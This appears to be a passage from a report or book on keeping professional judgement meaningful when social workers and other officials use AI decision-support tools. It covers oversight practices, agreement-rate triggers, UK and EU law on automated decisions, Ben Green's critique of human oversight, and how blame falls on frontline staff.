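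The practice panel, a small group of senior social workers, runs the new version of the software on 400 closed referrals. The software's suggestions match the workers' original priorities in 320 of them. Those workers had no suggestions to follow, so the panel can expect roughly 80% agreement when suggestions have no influence. The panel reads the other 80 referrals and finds that the software tends to miss urgent facts in attachments, such as a hospital letter. The head of adult social care approves the feature anyway, on condition that workers open the attachments and enter their own priority before they see the suggestion.

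### Changes that need fresh approval

A new default deserves as much scrutiny as a new product. Allegheny County already had a risk score when it introduced the firmer default for its high-risk group, and that default probably explains much of the rise in investigations of those families. An approval process that covered only new software would have missed the default, which was probably the most important change.

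Changes of use are harder to catch because no supplier announces them. A duty worker might start pasting the referral summary into her assessments, where her colleagues will read it as her own account. Managers can find out by asking staff in supervision what they now use the software for. A government-funded project does similar work nationally, identifying new uses of AI in adult social care and escalating the risks. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) draws on the project's discussions with suppliers and councils.

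Approving every software update would waste time, and a security fix shouldn't wait for a panel. The desk manager can ask whether an update shows staff anything new and whether it changes what happens if they do nothing. If it does neither, she can rerun the software on a fixed set of closed referrals and read those whose suggested priority has changed. The set needs to be fairly large, because if an update changes the priority of 1% of referrals, a set of 100 will show no change about 37% of the time, and a set of 300 about 5%.

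The council also needs a contract that gives it notice of updates and lets it switch off new features. Otherwise it can only approve changes that have already happened.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In a study published in September 2026, Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups of 80. The main analysis covered 218 of them, after excluding 12 who failed an attention check and 10 who answered too quickly. Each trainee worked through 12 classroom scenarios, choosing one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a pupil rarely volunteered answers in front of the class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation was random questioning, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

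One group answered, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation first, answered, and could then reread the scenario and revise. The third group had no AI. The first two groups each saw 12 recommendations, six of which were misleading.

When the advice was misleading, the trainees who judged first got 53.5% of their final answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first (odds ratio 1.91, 95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, which is not a significant difference (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.60 to 1.13). Trainees who saw misleading advice first did worse than the group without AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group. Even trainees who judged first switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice.

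Whether judging first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the raw percentages, judging first raised accuracy by 16 points when the advice was bad and lowered it by one point when the advice was good, so it would improve accuracy overall if more than about 6% of recommendations were wrong. But the adjusted odds ratio for good advice implies a loss of four or five points, which would raise that threshold to about one in five. The interval includes both a larger loss and no loss. An employer whose tool is wrong in 2% of cases therefore can't assume that judging first will make decisions more accurate. The employer may still want workers to judge first, because a recorded first judgement shows when the worker would have disagreed with the tool.

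The experiment has other limits. The participants were students at one university, and the recommendations were fixed texts that Yan had drafted with GPT-4 and then edited, so the participants could not question the AI. The same experts reviewed both the correct answers and the advice. The trainees had no class waiting and faced no consequences. The experiment can't show whether a social worker with 30 cases a day would still record honest first judgements a year later.

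In a care assessment, the social worker who visited the elderly man could enter her own rating of "high", "moderate" or "low", with one reason, before the software let her open its draft. She could dictate this in the car. But recording a judgement first won't help with a tool that selects cases, because a worker can't judge the needs of someone whose referral never reaches her.

### Time to check, and the same form either way

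Protected checking time is a number of minutes per case that managers can't fill with more cases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it maintains the chance that the superior is informed. A manager can protect it by timing some careful checks, setting the caseload accordingly, and timing checks again before anyone raises the caseload. If the job involves an AI transcription tool, the check has to happen before the supplier deletes the recording.

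Extra time is likely to be the most expensive of the seven practices, and it may achieve little by itself. In Yan's experiment, the trainees who saw the recommendation first could reread every scenario, yet their final answers matched both parts of the misleading recommendation in 46.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% for the group that judged first. Extra time is more useful to staff who have their own information to check the tool's output against, as Allegheny's screeners did.

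If agreeing with the tool and overriding it require the same paperwork, a worker no longer saves time by agreeing. In the example of the social worker with 30 cases a day, agreeing takes one minute and overriding takes 12. If she had to write a one-line reason in every case, each decision might take three minutes, or 90 minutes in total. That would save her time on a day with eight overrides, which currently takes 118 minutes. It would add an hour to a day when she agrees with the tool in every case, which currently takes 30 minutes.

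The reason a worker records should mention a fact about the person, because a worker could write "agree with suggestion" without opening the file. Dropping the longer override form removes a check on prejudiced or careless overrides, but a supervisor could replace that check by reading a random sample of decisions each month, half agreements and half overrides. The extra work of disagreeing deterred some of Allegheny's screeners, so requiring the same paperwork for agreeing and overriding would probably change some decisions.

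### Cases without the tool

Scheduled unassisted cases let staff practise and show whether the service could manage without the tool. If one referral in 20 were unassisted, five duty workers would each get about four such cases a month. A new worker probably needs more, and could do her first 50 without the software. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether unaided skill fades, so the unassisted cases are partly a precaution.

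If the software still suggests a priority for these referrals but hides it from workers, the panel can also use them to interpret the agreement rate. If agreement rises on these referrals too, the caseload has probably become easier or the software better. If it rises only where workers can see the suggestion, they are probably deferring to the software more. Twenty referrals a month is too few to show the difference, so the panel would have to look at a year's worth.

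When staff work on a case without the tool, the client loses any benefit it brings. In Colorado, children were less likely to go to hospital with an injury if staff could see a risk score, so hiding the score for practice might have led to some children being injured. A service with similar evidence that its tool helps clients should have its staff practise on closed cases.

### A trigger for rising agreement

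A trigger is a preset level of agreement at which a named body has to look at what is happening. The referral desk's trigger is 84%. If the true rate stayed at 80%, a desk with 400 referrals a month would reach 84% by chance in about one month in 40. A desk with 100 referrals a month would reach it about twice a year, so it needs a higher trigger or a longer period.

The panel should always compare the agreement rate with the original 80%. If it compared each month with the one before, the rate could rise by one percentage point a month and reach 90% without anyone having to act.

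Suppose agreement reaches 86% in January. The panel finds that workers' first judgements differ from the software's suggestions as often as they did at the start, but more workers now switch to the suggested priority, which is usually lower. It asks a colleague to read a sample of the referrals where workers switched, without telling her which priority came from the software. If she mostly agrees with the software, the panel can accept the shift and record the new rate in the register, which makes the transfer of authority a deliberate decision. If the software was wrong mainly about referrals with attachments, the panel can limit the shift by hiding suggestions for those. If the mistakes are common or serious, the panel can reverse the shift by switching the feature off.

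If the panel hasn't decided within 30 days, the feature should switch off automatically. An undecided transfer of judgement lasts because nobody has to do anything to keep it going, so without this rule the panel could let it continue simply by postponing its meeting.

A trigger is easy to run once the software counts agreement, but it won't detect a tool that strongly influenced workers from the first day unless the panel knows how often their unaided judgements would match the tool's. It also can't detect a summary that leaves out the urgent fact, because there is no recommendation to agree with, so the panel would need seeded errors for that. Managers shouldn't turn the 84% into a target for individual workers, who could stay below it by disagreeing about cases that don't matter.

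### What the English guidance asks for

The official English documents of 2026 are much more general than these practices. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and adult social care, comes closest to requiring some of them. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) sets out principles that providers must follow when they use AI. Under these principles, AI can enhance human decision-making but not replace it. Providers must continuously monitor and evaluate AI outputs, train their staff, assess the risks, and have systems for investigating problems.

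CQC requires providers to monitor the tool continuously, but this is only part of a trigger, because CQC sets no threshold and doesn't ask them to name a body that must act on what they find. A provider might also not see rising agreement with the tool as a problem. A decision register and fresh approval for changes would help a provider meet the principles on governance and accountability, though CQC doesn't ask for either by name. According to VODG's *AI in Adult Social Care*, the regulator will focus on how providers select, implement, oversee and monitor AI, so a dated register entry would be useful evidence for an inspector.

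CQC omits independent-first working, protected checking time, equal paperwork and scheduled unassisted cases. Its list of risks includes two of the problems these practices address, deskilling and the extra workload of human oversight, but its principles don't deal directly with either. One principle requires providers to offer non-digital routes to care for people who need them, which could incidentally keep some staff in practice without the software.

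Under the Department of Health and Social Care's September guide for care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), if a provider uses AI in care planning, a member of staff must review the plan for accuracy. The department also warns that there is little evidence yet that generative AI can create truly personalised plans. But a care worker could confirm every fact in a plan without considering whether she would have planned the same care. In the section on care planning, the department doesn't ask her to form a view first, or her employer to set aside time for the review.

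The same guide describes software that checks a person's face for signs of pain. The caregiver records the person's movements and sounds in the tool's framework, and the tool calculates an overall pain score. Independent-first working would be easy to add, because the caregiver could write down how much pain she thinks the person is in before the score appears.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, issued jointly by the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November 2026, is aimed mainly at councils and covers children's and adults' services. It is non-statutory, so it doesn't by itself create a new legal duty for councils. According to the announcement, it includes principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, along with practical advice. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that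 organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use".

That assigns the responsibility correctly, since a social worker can't reduce her own caseload or shorten the override form. All seven practices would fit under the headings of governance and professional oversight. The announcement doesn't mention any of them, but announcements leave out most of the detail. A council can adopt the practices whether or not the guidance recommends them.

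### Whether the practices use up the time saved

Managers may object that these practices take up the time they bought the tool to save. How much of that time the practices take up depends mostly on how much the tool saves on each decision.

The government says the tool in the Swindon pilot cut administrative time by 63%. The time to write up an assessment fell by the same percentage, so the two figures probably describe the same saving. The Department of Health and Social Care doesn't explain in its announcement how the times were measured or how many assessments they cover. If they are right, each write-up takes 2.5 hours less. A social worker could spend 5 minutes recording a first judgement, 20 minutes checking the draft against the recording and 5 minutes writing her reasons. Even if the pilot's write-up time includes none of these 30 minutes, she would keep four fifths of the saving.

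The objection is much stronger at the referral desk. Suppose the software saves four minutes per referral, or about 27 hours a month. At a minute each, first judgements in every case would take nearly 7 hours. At half a minute each, the one-line reasons would take more than 3 hours. Handling the unassisted referrals without the software would use a little over an hour of the saving, and the panel and the testing might take 5 hours. The total would be about 16 hours, or three fifths of the time saved. If the council asked for a first judgement in only one referral in four, the total would fall to about 11 hours, and the desk would keep more than half the saving.

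It is unclear whether judging first has to take longer. In Yan's experiment, the group that saw the recommendation first spent slightly longer on the task, but that group also had a separate review step that ordinary work wouldn't include.

Business cases tend to undervalue these practices. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that assessments of AI transcription tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. A council that evaluates its referral desk this way will count the 16 hours and leave out the visit that came a week too late.

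Sometimes the tool saves time only if nobody checks its output. The employer is then paying for a tool to make the decision, whatever its official policy. That may be acceptable if the decision is minor or the tool is very good at it. A council in this position could test the software's priorities against its social workers', much as the Swedish screening programme tested AI-supported reading. If the software did well enough and the law allowed it, the council could change "Who decides" in the register from the duty social worker to the software.

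## When the law counts a decision as human

A council that accurately names software as the decision-maker in its register may take on extra legal duties. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing", and UK law attaches special safeguards to them. If a social worker confirms the software's answer, the council can claim that a person decided and that these rules don't apply, whether she studied the file for an hour or clicked "confirm" without opening it. The law therefore gives employers a reason to keep a person in the process and to avoid finding out how little that person contributes.

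### The credit score that was a decision

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in case C-634/21, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) identifies three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, reliability or behaviour.

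If all three conditions hold, the GDPR prohibits the decision even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

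The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The regional data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

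The CJEU answered that the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically, which met the second condition. The score also met the third condition, a significant effect on OQ, because the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

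The judges also wanted to close a gap that would have left OQ with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had decided nothing. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

After *SCHUFA*, a signature at the end of the process no longer settles whether a decision counts as human, because a court can ask how much the person who signed relied on the software. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. That finding was how often lenders' decisions matched the score, which is weak evidence that the score influenced them, because a lender's own checks might pick up the same missed payments.

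### A child-protection score and a drafted assessment

Suppose an authority in the EU copied Allegheny County's high-risk protocol and got the same results. Staff would investigate 82% of the children whose score set the default to "screen in", which falls short of "almost all". The adjusted investigation rate for this group rose from 56% before the tool to 77% under the protocol, so most of these families would probably have been investigated anyway. The CJEU referred to a score that plays "a determining role" but gave no percentage. The authority could reasonably argue from these figures that its score does not play such a role, although it changes the outcome for about one family in five.

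The case would also differ from SCHUFA because the authority would both calculate and use the score. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it. Here, the authority couldn't blame a third party if it was unable to explain the score. But the judges' broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved, so a court could extend the ruling to a score produced in-house.

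If a court did so, the authority would need legislation that authorised the scoring and protected the families. Such legislation might be hard to get, because the GDPR's introductory text says that an automated measure of this kind "should not concern a child".

The elderly man's drafted assessment is harder to fit into the test. The tool evaluates him when it suggests a rating of "moderate", but not when it only transcribes his words. If the council's records showed that care packages matched the suggested rating in 98% of cases, the man's lawyer could argue that the council draws strongly on the software. The council could reply that the social worker met him, and that the draft matched her view because she had dictated that view to the tool. A record of her judgement before she saw the draft would help to settle this in a way that the agreement rate would not.

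The sentence "Independent on stairs" may have affected the help he got more than the rating did. But it is much harder to challenge under *SCHUFA*, because it looks like a description and nobody can say how often the council "follows" it. A test designed for scores is therefore unlikely to cover a tool that influences decisions by leaving something out.

The test best fits tools that select cases. In the mental health service that books the 200 highest-scoring referrals out of 1,000, patients who score below the cut-off never get an appointment, and no clinician opens their files. If going without an assessment significantly affects a patient, the score looks like a solely automated decision about each of the other 800, even though clinicians make every decision about the 200.

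### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK had already left the EU when the CJEU decided *SCHUFA*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

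Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, draft guidance published on 31 March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that a person should review the decision at a point where the review actually affects the outcome. She should be able to influence the result and have the authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision.

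A person has to be meaningfully involved in every decision. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because some people would then get a decision that nobody had reviewed. Under this reading, if a social worker has 30 cases and time to read only 15 files, she is meaningfully involved in those 15 decisions. The other 15, where she accepts the recommendation without reading the file, are solely automated, even though her name is on them. The ICO also expects the employer to record how the person was involved.

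For the mental health service, full compliance would take about 67 hours of clinician time a month, assuming five minutes on each of the 800 unbooked referrals. If the service can't spare that time, it has to treat the ranking as automated decision-making and meet the legal conditions. The ICO lists access to medical interventions among the things that can make a decision significant.

Those conditions are stricter in health and social care than "more permissive" suggests. If an automated decision uses special category data, which includes health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent. Without consent, it must meet a substantial public interest condition, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Mental health referrals and care assessments almost always contain health data, so for doctors and social workers the UK system is still quite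 close to a ban with exceptions. A school that let software award grades would usually have more freedom, but would still have to provide the safeguards.

Under the ICO's draft, people who design a system are not meaningfully involved in its later decisions, because they never consider an individual case. Yet much official discretion has passed to these designers, according to Bovens and Zouridis. The draft also excludes people who only enter the data. Excluding them is sensible for a clerk who copies figures from a form. But a caseworker who raises "conflict at home" from 2 to 3 because she wants the family to get more support has controlled the outcome, and the result may still count as solely automated in law.

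In 2019 the ICO gave more direct advice about rubber-stamping. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO said reviewers should be confident that their employer won't penalise them for overriding the software. It also said that their decisions might count as solely automated if they routinely agreed with the software and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Evidence of assessment matters because careful reviewers may also routinely agree with an accurate tool. The five criteria in the 2026 draft mention neither penalties nor routine agreement, although the ICO says the list isn't exhaustive.

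The guidance may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, before the code. In an impact assessment dated May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

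### Duties that apply even when a person decides

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" AI systems because of what the systems are for, mostly regardless of who made the decision. A hospital or benefits office therefore can't avoid these duties by having an employee sign the result.

Four articles of the EU AI Act bear on professional judgement. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to follow the instructions for use and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the effects on fundamental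 rights before they first use such a system. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that harm them.

The duty to follow instructions addresses the problem of tools being used in ways their developers did not intend. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a ten-item questionnaire that predicts which patients may misuse opioids. Its developer wanted doctors to watch high-scoring patients more carefully, but some clinics have used the score to refuse or withdraw pain relief. The Act would not cover the questionnaire, which isn't an AI system, but an AI tool could drift into a new use in the same way.

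The Act's oversight rules deal less well with caseloads. A developer can meet much of Article 14 by supplying an override button, but can't stop an employer from giving each user 60 cases a day. Only the duty in Article 26 to give overseers "support" seems to address that problem, and the Act doesn't specify how much time counts as support.

Article 86 could help the elderly man more than the GDPR does. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so he could ask about the software's role even though a social worker signed the assessment. But the council could answer properly only if it had measured that role. He would also have to live in the EU, and the tool would have to count as high-risk. Article 6 can exempt a system from that category if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment and does not profile people. A supplier of transcription software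 would probably claim this exemption. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU refused to treat the credit score as merely preparatory, so the exemption should be harder to defend once the tool starts to rate people's needs.

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The amended *Article 113* sets one date for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and a later one for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

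| Field | Example | Why it can be high-risk | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Software that marks exams | Annex III use | 2 December 2027 |
| Public benefits | Software that assesses eligibility | Annex III use | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Software that reads mammograms | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, the Annex III duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so teachers and benefit claimants have to wait 16 months longer for them. Child protection doesn't appear by name in Annex III. A score used to help decide which families receive support might fall under essential public services, but a score used to send an investigator to a family is harder to classify.

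It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14, 26 and 27, while Article 86 is in a different chapter. But Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are postponed. Someone who asked for an explanation before December 2027 might therefore find that the right to one exists but no system yet counts as high-risk.

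### Requiring a doctor and authorising software

Some legislatures have specified who must decide. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's clinical history and the treating provider's recommendation.

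The rule deliberately restricts only denials, so software can still approve a claim. This makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. But requiring a physician would not by itself have stopped the bulk denials that ProPublica reported at Cigna, because doctors signed those. The duty to consider the patient's history is more useful against a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim. To enforce that duty, a regulator would need the insurer's records of how long reviewers spent on each case.

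New Zealand has taken the opposite approach by allowing its Ministry of Social Development to approve automated systems to make decisions under a wide range of welfare provisions. Parliament passed the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026) on 29 May 2026, and it became law on 4 June. The ministry has said the changes won't involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

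Its first use under the new rules involves very little judgement. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) covers regular reviews of two benefits for people who look after children whose parents can't. Since 1 July, the software has continued a benefit if the recipient confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspended it if they don't reply by the deadline. It also identifies people whose circumstances exempt them from review.

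A suspension can still do serious harm, for example to a grandmother who missed the letter because she was in hospital. In the UK, it might fall outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO's draft distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that applies a simple rule set by a human, and "suspend if there is no reply" looks like a simple rule.

The power is much broader than this first use. Under the previous law, the ministry could automate decisions only about certain listed matters. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, removed that list. The Bill's clause on automated systems did not limit automation to "rules-based" processes, although *Modernising our processes*, from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, presents the change as a way to automate more of them. The clause required the ministry to have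 a standard that covers seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight, and to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about it. The ministry would therefore not have to return to Parliament to automate a decision that requires judgement.

The law makes the transfer of authority visible, but it received little scrutiny. Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that Parliament debated it under urgency, so it skipped the select committee stage, where the public could have commented. The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for MPs, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), records that the Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about the general power and that officials had not consulted Māori on the specific proposals, although Māori are overrepresented in the welfare system.

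In that statement, the ministry had to say whether the Bill creates or amends a power to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights. It answered no, although elsewhere in the statement it accepts that automated reviews could reduce or stop people's payments. It presumably reasoned that the power to stop payments already existed and that the Bill only let software exercise it. If so, even a form designed to alert MPs to significant powers can leave out the transfer of an existing power from people to software.

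California's approach suits decisions that need professional judgement, while New Zealand's suits those that need almost none. Each becomes risky when applied to other kinds of decision. A doctor who is legally required to decide may simply confirm the software's answer, and a ministry with a general power to automate may gradually use it for harder questions.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

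Under the New Zealand ministry's standard, staff who can't remove or sufficiently reduce an unintended bias in software must add "substantial human involvement", and the decision then no longer counts as automated. The ministry assumes that a person can correct for bias that the designers couldn't remove.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, challenges this assumption. He examined about 40 such policies and argued that the evidence shows people can't do what the policies ask. The experiments in which radiologists and physicians accepted wrong advice support him. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by making flawed tools seem legitimate. An agency that wouldn't let a biased tool decide alone may feel able to use it if an official oversees it. If the tool then harms someone, the agency can blame the official.

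Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. None of the laws described above clearly requires this evidence. Article 27 of the AI Act, for instance, requires a public body to describe its oversight measures, but not to test whether its staff catch errors.

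*Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that if a company keeps secret how its software makes predictions, even a perfectly attentive official can't know how much weight to give them. The chapter discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing risk scores from software whose workings were a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the scores had not been "determinative" and the judge had other reasons for it. The CJEU considered a similar question in *SCHUFA*, but it relied on what lenders usually did, while the Wisconsin court relied largely on the judge's own account of his reasoning.

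The chapter's medical example is more troubling. Doctors use formulas to choose doses of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, but researchers developed most of these formulas in groups that were over 95% white European. There is robust evidence that the formulas give Black patients too low a dose. A doctor who checks the calculation will find no error, because the mistake is in the formula. Someone has to test the tool on the relevant patients before a doctor uses it.

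A good reply to Green is that people sometimes do oversee tools well. Allegheny's screeners did when the software showed wrong scores, probably because they could also draw on the phone call and the original records. They didn't know how the tool weighed its data, so their success also suggests that oversight can be useful without that knowledge. Green's argument is therefore strongest against oversight by people who see only what the software shows them, and it supports testing each oversight arrangement separately.

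Requiring proof before adoption can also do harm. In Colorado, access to a risk score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries, so if a county waited three years for perfect evidence, some children might be hurt in the meantime. Existing practice has rarely had to pass a similar test. Nobody required the Dutch grants office to prove that its officials were fair before they awarded grants, and they gave women smaller ones. A fairer standard would compare the tool and the people overseeing it with current practice. The Colorado trial made this comparison while the county was using the score.

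Apart from catching errors, a person can be valuable because she can listen to a claimant, explain the decision and notice when the rules produce an absurd result. Evidence that radiologists miss unmarked cancers has little bearing on these abilities. But if they are why the law requires a person, she needs time with the claimant more than time with the software's output. A rule that only requires her to review the output doesn't give her a meeting with the claimant or time for one.

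Agencies could gather the evidence Green demands with existing methods, such as planting errors in closed cases to see whether staff catch them, or running a trial that hides the tool's output in half the cases. Some would find that their staff change almost none of the tool's outputs. They would then have to improve the oversight, stop using the tool, or ask the legislature for explicit permission to let it decide.

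## Who answers for the decision and how it can be challenged

A professional can lose control of a decision and still have to answer for it. Her name is on the assessment, so she faces the complaint or the disciplinary hearing, even if a default setting, her caseload or a machine-drafted sentence determined the result. The person affected knows who signed the assessment, but he may need to challenge a formula that she has never seen.

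### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the way people can take the blame for systems they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. This can happen "accidentally or intentionally", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

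Elish drew the idea from high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, an Air France crash and a collision involving a self-driving Uber car, according to Memex, the newspaper columnist John Naughton's blog. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. Operators thought the light meant the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. They then made a serious mistake by cutting back the emergency water supply, but they were relying on a light that someone else had designed.

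Suppose software turns an ambiguous answer into "Independent on stairs" in an assessment, and a social worker trusts those words. An investigator can quickly find out who signed the assessment, but it takes much longer to find out why the software made a hesitant answer sound confident, and even the supplier may not know.

Elish chose prominent accidents, so her paper can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. Her idea also applies only to people who had limited control. The expert in the Cornwall case chose to use Copilot and could have written her reports without it, so the judge had good reason to criticise her. A social worker whose manager allows five minutes per draft is much more like the operators Elish describes.

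Following the tool may protect a professional from blame at the time, but after a scandal her employer can say that the tool was only advisory and that she should have overridden it.

Blaming a professional for an error she had no means of catching won't help her catch the next one, and it lets the people who could have prevented the error carry on as before. Excusing professionals for errors they could have caught, however, might give them less reason to check.

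### What British social workers answer for

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers "assume full responsibility" for AI transcription tools, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that they do so despite a lack of training and guidance, and repeats the Institute's warning of a "great risk" that inaccurate information will enter care records.

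These findings describe how responsibility works in practice, and no court has ruled on the point. In England the council has the duty to assess someone's needs, so a person harmed by a wrong assessment would normally bring a claim against it. But the profession's regulator can discipline the social worker, though not the council or the software company.

James Arrowsmith, a partner at the law firm Browne Jacobson, says a tool's draft may be at least 95% accurate and that the risks lie in the rest. His figure is an illustration, but if each draft contains 60 statements and 5% are wrong, a social worker who completes ten assessments a month receives 30 false statements. If she catches 27 of them, three still go into people's records each month under her name. An investigator who opens one of those files will see an obvious mistake that she failed to correct, but no record of the 27 she caught.

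The Institute also found no consensus on when the tools should be used. This makes it harder for a social worker accused of carelessness to defend herself, because professionals usually do so by trying to show that they did what a competent colleague would have done. If her employer has also given her no training, she has little evidence to offer.

### Professional, employer or supplier

The professional, her employer or the supplier could be mainly responsible for a tool's mistakes. They differ in what they can see, what they can change and what they have the resources to check.

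| | Can see | Can change | Can afford to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | The client, and her own cases | One answer at a time | A few minutes' worth per case |
| Employer | Decisions by all its staff, with complaints and reviews | Caseloads, forms, defaults, training, and whether to use the tool | A few hundred cases, if it sets money aside |
| Supplier | How the tool works, and error reports from many customers | The tool itself, for every customer | Thousands of test cases, but rarely what happened to the client |

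Suppose an update causes a transcription tool to drop expressions of doubt from 2% of its drafts. A social worker with ten assessments a month would get one faulty draft every five months, and would probably think it was a one-off mistake. A council with 500 assessments a month would get ten. If it checked a random 50 drafts against the recordings, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one faulty draft. A supplier with 85 such councils would send out 850 faulty drafts a month, and could have found the problem by running the old and new versions on the same recordings before the release.

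The supplier can therefore find this fault most easily. But a supplier that had to answer for everything would probably add a warning to check every line, which would leave the checking to the social worker. The supplier also can't control her caseload, and it wasn't in the room when the elderly man looked at his daughter before he answered.

Making the professional answer for everything is worse, because then nobody with the power to fix the tool has much reason to do so. She should answer for what she knew and what she would have noticed in the time she had. The missing doubt is partly her fault if she saw the man hesitate and had 20 minutes to check the draft, but mostly her employer's if her manager had allowed her five.

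The employer is the best place for an affected person to take a complaint first. It chose the tool, sets the caseload, and can require the supplier by contract to fix faults or pay for them. A small care provider may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract, but its client is even less able to pursue a software company. If clients had to work out whether the professional, the employer or the supplier was at fault before they could complain, each could send them to another, much as OQ could not get an explanation from either the credit agency or the lender.

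### Finding out what the tool did

A decision is contestable if the person affected knows the reasons for it and can take their objections to a reviewer who can change the result. They must first learn that a tool played a part. The elderly man's letter contains the word "moderate" and a social worker's name, so he has no reason to ask about software.

The royal commission on Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that raised false debts against welfare recipients, wanted agencies to tell people when decisions about them are automated and how to challenge the outcome. It also called for plain-language explanations and for business rules and algorithms to be open to independent experts, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An agency can avoid the duty to notify people if it believes that its staff make the decisions, as it usually will when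 judgement has passed to a tool without anyone deciding that it should.

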